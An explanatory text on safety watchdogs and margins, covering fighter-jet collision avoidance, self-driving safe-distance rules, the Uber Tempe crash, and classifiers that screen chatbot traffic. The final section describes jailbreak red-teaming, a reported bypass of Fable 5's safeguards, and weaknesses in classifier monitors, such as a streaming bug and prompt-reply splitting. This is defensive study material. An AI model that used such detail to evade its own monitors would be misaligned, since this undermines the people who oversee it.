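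Crashes that the system failed to prevent are harder to count. The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s with Auto GCAS have had no accidents in which a pilot flew a working aircraft into the ground, but Popular Science mentions a member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, who died in training in 2018 after losing consciousness. Whether that death contradicts the claim depends on whether the system was fitted and switched on, and on how investigators classified the crash. The often-quoted figure that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such deaths is an estimate based on past accidents rather than a result from service.

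The main flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 141 hours. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which by the usual rule of thumb suggests a failure rate below 0.2% under similar conditions. But the test team chose the conditions carefully. Skoog explains in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* that engineers simulated every run first. Crews began with at least four seconds to spare and worked down to 1.5 seconds.

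The last flight was partly a test for unwanted activations. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) quotes an engineer on board who saw dirt rising from the desert floor and had "no nuisance activations". That is encouraging, but one flight is not enough to establish a false alarm rate. The Air Force kept adjusting the predictions and buffers after 2010, in part to reduce unwanted activations further.

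Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version for light aircraft in more than 60,000 simulated dangerous situations, and it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. They also replayed recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, about 3,000 hours, to see when the system would have taken over. But on over 30% of these flights it would have done so needlessly, often near airports, where pilots approach the ground on purpose. That is at least one needless recovery for about every 75 minutes of flying, and few pilots would leave such a system on. Replaying recordings is useful for testing other watchdogs too, because it can reveal false alarms before the watchdog has any control.

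### Thirty years of development

Engineers built the first version in the mid-1980s to protect an experimental F-16 during other tests. It used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below the aircraft but could not detect a mountain ahead. They added digital terrain maps in 1992, and in 1995 the system saved the test aircraft. The United States and Sweden demonstrated a version for ordinary F-16s in 1998, but the aircraft needed new hardware that was too expensive at the time. Upgrades for other purposes later supplied that hardware, and the final test programme began in 2007.

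Money was only one obstacle. Pilots feared losing control of their aircraft, and some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash. An analysis that had helped to halt the programme left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, added the hours in a review that began in 2003 and concluded that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft. Skoog gives a return of 23 to 1. Both figures are forecasts by supporters of the programme, and neither includes a total development cost.

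Fitting the system to older aircraft is still slow. Early F-16s have analogue flight computers that cannot run the software, so Griffin and colleagues designed digital modules that fit into spare slots and leave the original circuits unchanged. Taiwan was waiting for this kind of upgrade when it lost an F-16 at sea in January 2026. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed.

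Demand has nevertheless grown. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule. The US Navy plans to install it on two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for its F-16s, as Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports.

### Runtime protection on the X-62A

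The X-62A is a modified F-16 that an AI agent can fly, so it is well suited to testing a watchdog that supervises an AI instead of a human pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the risks of a hypothetical flight in which a neural network would join another aircraft in formation. A software supervisor would keep the network away from the other aircraft and inside a permitted area. Separate safety trips could switch off the experimental controls, and a human safety pilot would be ready to take over.

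*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar supervisor in a simulation of the X-62A. A neural network trained by trial and error flew towards another aircraft, and the supervisor changed its commands to avoid a collision. The paper left tests on a real aircraft to future work.

The flight results that followed came from a human pilot. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a supervisor called Guardrails on five flights of the X-62A. Instead of taking over at the last moment, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

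$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta h}$$

Here *h* is the smallest clearance the aircraft would have from any limit if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β sets how sharply the supervisor reacts. If *h* is in seconds and β is 1, the backup's share is 0.7% with five seconds of clearance, 14% with two, and 100% at the limit. The pilot gradually loses influence as the aircraft nears a limit and regains it as the aircraft turns away.

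The pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. Guardrails passed all 14 tests. In one, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both boundaries. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in five, although the tests were harder than ordinary flying because the pilot was trying to cause a breach.

The g-force test also shows why a margin is useful even with a mathematical guarantee. Singletary and colleagues limited the commanded force to between 0.2 and 4 g. In their simplified model the aircraft never overshoots a command, so this should have been enough, but the real aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. They still count the test as a success, but a slightly lower limit on the commands would probably have prevented the breach.

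Blending suits steering commands better than many other decisions because an aircraft can turn half as sharply, while a hospital has no halfway option between disclosing a patient's diagnosis and withholding it. Guardrails also has no single moment of takeover to count, so a record of "saves" would be harder to compile than for Auto GCAS.

### Ethical requirements with the same features

The evidence for Auto GCAS exists because everyone agrees that hitting the ground is harmful, instruments can measure how close the aircraft is, and pilots already knew a recovery that works. The aircraft also records each activation for later review. An ethical requirement needs similar features before anyone can collect comparable evidence about it.

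An insulin pump that must not cause dangerously low blood sugar is similar to the aircraft system in several ways. The harm is clear, a sensor measures glucose, and the pump can stop delivering insulin and log every stop. But insulin already in the body keeps working for hours, so the pump has to stop delivery long before blood sugar becomes dangerously low.

A watchdog enforcing rules against disclosing private data has no comparable distance to measure, but software can hold a message until a check is complete. The last safe moment to intervene is just before the message is sent, and waiting until then has few drawbacks. The watchdog would still need a reliable record of consent.

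A watchdog can measure how close lending decisions are to a fairness limit, but its correction can do harm, because reversing a decision can deny someone a loan. Humiliation is even less like a ground collision, because it has no agreed threshold and can build up over a whole conversation. A watchdog that waits until the last moment would therefore allow much of the harm.

The ranking of goals may not transfer to AI systems either. In uncertain cases, Auto GCAS leaves control with a trained pilot, who will usually avoid the ground without help. A watchdog that did the same with an untested AI component would leave control with a system that nobody yet has good reason to trust.

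## Safe distances and a disabled brake in automated driving

Auto GCAS can predict a collision from a map because the ground doesn't move, but a self-driving car has to keep clear of people whose next move can't be known in advance. In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a rule for how much room such a car should leave. A year later, a test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a factory-fitted emergency brake, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the computer was driving.

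### A duty of care as a distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model is based on the duty of care, a legal principle under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It isn't meant to keep the car out of every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

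They also doubted that test driving could ever establish this. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

RSS consists of five rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
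3. Don't insist on right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Drive cautiously wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, as long as doing so doesn't cause another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap when one car follows another:

$$d=\max\left\{0,\;\; v\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}$$

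- *d* is the gap between the front of the following car and the back of the car ahead.
- *v* is the speed of the following car, and $v_f$ the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until the following car brakes.
- *a* is the most the following car might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards.
- *B* is the hardest the car ahead is assumed to brake.

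The formula describes a bad but plausible case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at *B* while the follower is still accelerating. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers before it stops, which reduces the gap the follower needs.

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², a response time of one second requires a gap of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the follower responds in half a second, the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. Near a response time of one second, each further tenth of a second adds 3.3 m. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that send some of their driving functions to outside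 computers, where a slow network would lengthen ρ and so the required gap.

When the gap falls below *d*, the follower must accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was still safe just before this, so there is enough room to avoid a collision if the assumptions hold. The proof in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* repeats this argument for every later unsafe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that no collisions occur using a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof.

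RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only if both distances are too short. A car can work out the required response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one, which keeps the amount of computation small. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, says RSS was originally meant as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions. Used this way, RSS is a watchdog component whose threshold is contact with another road user and whose margin is the whole of *d*.

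### What the braking assumptions decide

Most of the numbers in the formula describe the follower, and engineers can measure them, but *B* describes a stranger's car. The table shows how the 56.5 m gap changes when the designers choose other values for *B*. The last column assumes a single lane of 5 m cars, all keeping exactly the minimum gap at 20 m/s.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
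|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | 1,970 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| No limit | 81.5 m | 830 |

If the formula sets no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the follower must treat that car as if it were already standing still. If the formula assumes a limit of 4 m/s², a lane carries more than twice as many cars, but some of them will brake harder than that. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower behaves as badly as the formula allows, they collide at about 51 km/h.

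Choosing *B* therefore means deciding how much risk people in the car ahead should bear so that everyone can travel more freely. We can calculate the consequences of each value using physics, but that doesn't tell us which value is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for ice or rain. Leaving the choice to regulators seems right, since a manufacturer gains from a car that keeps up with traffic and bears only part of the harm when an assumption is wrong.

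The assumptions also affect who takes the blame. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats compliance with the rules as strong evidence that a car acted responsibly, and a road user who broke them as liable for the collision. This is convenient for courts because a computer can check the rules against recorded data. But *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a car may help other people by departing from the prescribed response. For example, a car that lets an ambulance through by moving closer to the car ahead than the rules allow could still be liable under RSS for a collision that follows.

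Regulators have not used the main technical standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, to settle the values. IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, published it in April 2022. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group until that year, when someone from Waymo became acting chair, according to a status report from IEEE (2022). The standard favours no technology, so it doesn't require manufacturers to use RSS. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any such safety model must consider, and a separate guide from 2024 describes ways to find suitable values. Perception errors are explicitly outside the scope of the standard and its 2025 amendment, according to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page. A car could therefore take every listed assumption into account and still hit someone it had failed to recognise.

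### Fewer collisions, slower journeys

Mobileye wanted RSS to permit agile driving, because a car that leaves too much room blocks traffic and confuses other drivers. The full title of *Vision Zero* promises to eliminate accidents "without Compromising Traffic Throughput". Later simulations support the safety claim better than the claim about throughput.

*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applied RSS to air taxis flying one behind another. None collided, even when some broke the speed limit. When six or more aircraft entered the corridor, a fixed separation had to be at least 1,200 m to match this result. When all aircraft kept to the speed limit, fixed separations below 800 m also prevented collisions, with smaller gaps and shorter flights than under RSS. RSS is therefore a better choice if speeding is common, but it is less efficient if speeding is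 rare.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested RSS around a neural network that drove a simulated car on 160 routes, half of them with unusual hazards. RSS issued a brake command whenever the distance was unsafe. The network's driving score, which reflects both progress and infractions, rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the share of routes it completed successfully fell from 63.8% to 55.6%, a loss of 13 routes. With only one run per route, chance may explain part of the fall. The other five conventional safeguards tested also reduced the success rate, one of them to 46.3%. In one example, a car braked early enough but then stayed stopped until the route timed out.

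Some needless interventions result from the RSS formula itself. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, and this conservatism as desirable for a safety guarantee. It also notes that a car may still be able to avoid a collision by steering when braking can no longer prevent it. A safeguard that can only brake has to act earlier than one that can also steer, so more of its interventions will be needless.

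### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 44 mph under the control of software that Uber was developing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the car's records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

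| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
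| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The sensors had detected her in time, but the software failed to predict her path. It reclassified her repeatedly, and it discarded an object's past positions with every reclassification. The software also had no category for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered such people and the company trained them for it.

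The woman did not have the right of way, and the NTSB found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that suggested impairment. But Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' fifth rule is much the same, and applies whether or not the other person is at fault.

### A second added to prevent false alarms

Uber's engineers had built the pause at 1.2 seconds into the design. They defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

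The worry about needless braking was reasonable. A car that brakes hard for no reason at 45 mph may get hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't attribute this to needless braking. Real emergencies were also rare. Uber's fleet had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, so one false detection every 1,000 miles would have caused about 550 needless emergency stops there.

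Uber's approach to false alarms is harder to defend. When the software detected a hazard, it waited one second before responding and didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If the hazard was still there, the software braked firmly only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Auto GCAS also intervenes late, but it does so while its recovery can still succeed.

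The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the pause began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have helped only a little. Uber had weakened its emergency braking in several ways, and its perception software had already used up most of the available time.

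### The brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own system for warning the driver and braking automatically for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It worked when a person was driving but was switched off when Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

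Neither reason for disabling the brake concerns false alarms. The evidence fits a compatibility problem that Uber chose not to solve before testing on public roads. The one-second pause is the better example of how false alarms lead people to weaken a safeguard.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

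These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo had an interest in the outcome and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The figure of 10 mph is also lower than the system's stated limits suggest. Volvo designed the system to reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph before it hit a pedestrian, which from nearly 44 mph leaves about 16. But an impact at 16 mph is still far less dangerous than one at 39. And when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed track with the same model of car and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

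### The person who was supposed to intervene

With both automatic safeguards weakened or off, Uber relied on the operator. It told her to watch the road and keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

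The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation improves. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and its managers rarely checked the videos of operators.

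A human supervisor is a poor substitute for a watchdog that produces too many false alarms, because the supervisor has almost nothing to do for thousands of miles and then must respond correctly within about a second.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had:

- moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so that the factory brake could stay on;
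- removed the one-second pause, and allowed the software to brake hard even if it could only soften an impact;
- raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³;
- programmed the software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and to expect people to cross anywhere;
- put two employees in each car again, with a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds;
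- set up a separate safety department.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. This suggests that better perception can make such a pause unnecessary. However, a car at 25 mph seldom needs to brake as hard as one at 45 mph, so false alarms might have become a problem again at the higher speed.

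Designers should account for the drawbacks of needless interventions from the start when they build a watchdog. Drivers can respond to such interventions by switching the system off as easily as engineers can. In *Vision Zero*, Mobileye proposed a version of RSS for ordinary cars that drivers could switch off if they wanted full control, though the company expected most people to accept the system's mild interventions.

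### A monitor with separate perception

A safe-distance rule might not have saved the woman in Tempe. RSS needs the position and speed of everyone nearby. If it had relied on Uber's perception software, it would have been checking distances to an object whose history the software kept losing and whose speed was often unknown.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make this criticism of RSS and two similar safeguards. They distinguish between a car's model of what is around it and its model of how those things move. Engineers can write and verify the model of motion because it is largely physics, but the model of the surroundings usually comes from machine learning. If the driving software and its monitor share that model, they also share its errors, so neither can account for a pedestrian missing from it. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026)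 adds that monitors based on distances and speeds are not designed to detect when an AI driver misunderstands a direction or reacts to something that isn't there.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the monitor its own sensors, or at least its own perception software. That software could be simpler than the main system's because it wouldn't need to distinguish bicycles from pedestrians. It could treat everything as an obstacle and draw a generous box around it. Volvo's brake came close to this independence, since it had its own radar and camera and did not use Uber's classifications. The watchdog of the care robot in the corridor likewise needs a separate sensor, because a fault in a shared one would give both the watchdog and the main system false readings.

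However, separate development does not make failures independent. Suppose the driving software and the monitor each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But some people are hard for any system to recognise, such as someone lying on the road in the dark. If the monitor misses 1% of the people whom the driving software misses, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible amount of testing can validate full independence, so they treat diversity as helpful but not as a guarantee.

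They therefore propose layers like those in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down. In a car, the main AI would drive, and a second AI with different perception would correct it early and gently. A simple emergency brake would back them up. It would use no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. If a cardboard box lay on the road, the main AI might recognise it and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency brake would detect only an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The second AI would already have changed lanes to be safe. The middle layer reduces false alarms as well as collisions, because the crude brake rarely has to act.

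This is persuasive, but the emergency brake remains the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Braking is also sometimes the wrong response. A brake simple enough to verify may cover too few dangers to support a guarantee for the whole car.

The simulations in *AutoAgent0* give some evidence that additional perception helps. Its researchers added safeguards one by one to the same driving network and averaged three runs:

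| Safeguards | Collisions per route | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Rule-based check of each planned path | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| The same, with extra perception tools | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| The same, with recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The rule-based check prevented most collisions but left the car stuck more often. The extra perception tools compared camera and laser data and used a vision-language model to interpret the scene. They reduced collisions further and raised the success rate, because they removed false detections as well as finding missed people. Some of the gain may come from better perception rather than independence, since the tools included detectors trained specifically for pedestrians and obstacles.

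Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, let the car finish more routes but nearly tripled collisions. Choosing between the last two rows again means deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of progress. The vision-language model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which is acceptable for a car stuck behind an obstacle but would have been too slow in Tempe.

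Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend recording breaches of a margin even when no harm follows. If cars are supposed to stay a metre away from pedestrians, a car that often comes closer may have a dirty sensor, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest a design fault. Uber could have counted how often its software reclassified the same object. Its operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so the count would probably have revealed the problem while people were still crossing safely.

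## Classifiers that screen what a chatbot reads and writes

A car's watchdog can measure distance and time, but no physical measurement distinguishes a harmless chemistry answer from one that would help someone make a weapon. Chatbot developers instead train a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI model, to score each prompt and each piece of the reply by how likely it is to be harmful. When the score exceeds a set level, the system stops the reply.

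Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests of "Constitutional Classifiers", an added safeguard for its chatbot, Claude. They screen what Claude reads and writes, mainly for material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

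### Where to set the level

Suppose the score *p* is an accurate estimate of the probability that an exchange is harmful. If letting a harmful exchange through costs *H* and refusing a harmless one costs *C*, blocking is the better choice whenever

$$pH>(1-p)\,C,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If letting a harmful exchange through is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the system should block every exchange with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the exchanges just above that threshold are harmless. The ethical margin is the gap between 1% and the probability at which a careful reader would judge the content harmful, perhaps 50%.

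Nobody knows how many refused homework questions are as bad as one set of instructions for a nerve agent, so developers start by deciding how many false alarms to accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set limits on false alarms and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, the classifiers could raise the false alarm rate by at most half a percentage point. The designers of Auto GCAS similarly started from the largest margin that pilots would accept.

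A margin can also cover subjects close to the prohibited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block even though the company knows they are probably harmless. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

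| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
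| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some false alarms |

The margin is also meant to absorb minor jailbreaks. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for over two weeks. Anthropic said the jailbreak had only reached into the margin, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding.

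Anthropic has an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, though its comparison with other models is a reasonable test. The episode suggests that a margin reassures outsiders only if they agree on where the real limit is. Unlike an aircraft stall, dangerous help with hacking has no agreed definition.

### From written rules to training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and developers can't easily collect real conversations in which a chatbot explains how to make a chemical weapon. Sharma and colleagues generate them from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. It names prohibited categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The procedure is as follows:

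1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by adding known types of jailbreak.
4. Engineers add a pool of harmless material from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

Without the permitted categories, a classifier could learn to block chemistry in general. When a new danger appears, developers can change the constitution and generate new training examples. However, the constitution only shapes the training data, so nobody can prove that the classifier follows it, whereas De Sanctis and colleagues could check each of their robot's instructions against its rules.

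### Checking a reply while it appears

Chatbots display their replies a few words at a time, and users would have to wait if a classifier needed the whole text. Anthropic's output classifier therefore produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of one. Each score $p_t$ estimates whether the *complete* reply will be harmful, given the first *t* tokens. The system stops at the first score above the level τ, so it blocks a reply of *T* tokens if

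$$\max_{t\le T}\,p_t>\tau$$

A classifier has many chances to make a mistake in a long reply, much as a fairness monitor does when it checks continuously. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier partly on the highest score so far, which matches how the system uses it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single spike is not enough to trigger the classifier.

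They also address a problem with the labels, which apply to a whole reply even though a harmful reply often begins harmlessly. If half the replies with a certain opening turn harmful later, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the classifier can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

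The rest of the system must react quickly too. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One tester seemed to have completely defeated the safeguard until the researchers found the error.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that got the prototype to answer ten test questions about weapons. No reported technique got it to answer all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

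Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with each. If an attacker asks once at each of ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer each time, the chance of getting all ten answers is only 0.6%. A second independent attempt at each step would raise that chance to 17%.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with smaller classifiers, more permitted categories and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated attacks that used methods absent from its training. The classifiers raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% with Claude alone to over 95%.

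On 5,000 real conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers increased the computation needed to produce replies by 23.7%.

These are good results, but the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate come from different systems. The improved version was tested against a fixed set of attacks, whereas a person can change tactics after each refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, reports that a bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

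### A cheap check before an expensive one

The 2025 design scored prompts and replies separately, and some attacks produced replies that looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the prompt. Used alone, it roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers.

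They reduced the computation required by using a cascade. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to another check rather than a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a lightweight layer quickly discarded most of the negatives.

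In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude computes internally while writing. Claude has already done most of the work, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on a small Claude model examines the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

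$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe is less separate from the AI component than most watchdogs, since it depends on Claude's own calculations. However, on attack attempts, its scores agree less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agree with each other, so using the probe and the external classifier together catches more attacks than using either alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of diversity for cars.

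In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on real Claude traffic as a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live system. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check. The complete system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, or about one in 110 of those sent to the second check.

The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

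| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

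The gain in protection is less certain. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final version over about 1,700 hours. At the old rate of discovery, they would have found three or four serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, although the programme itself had found none that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

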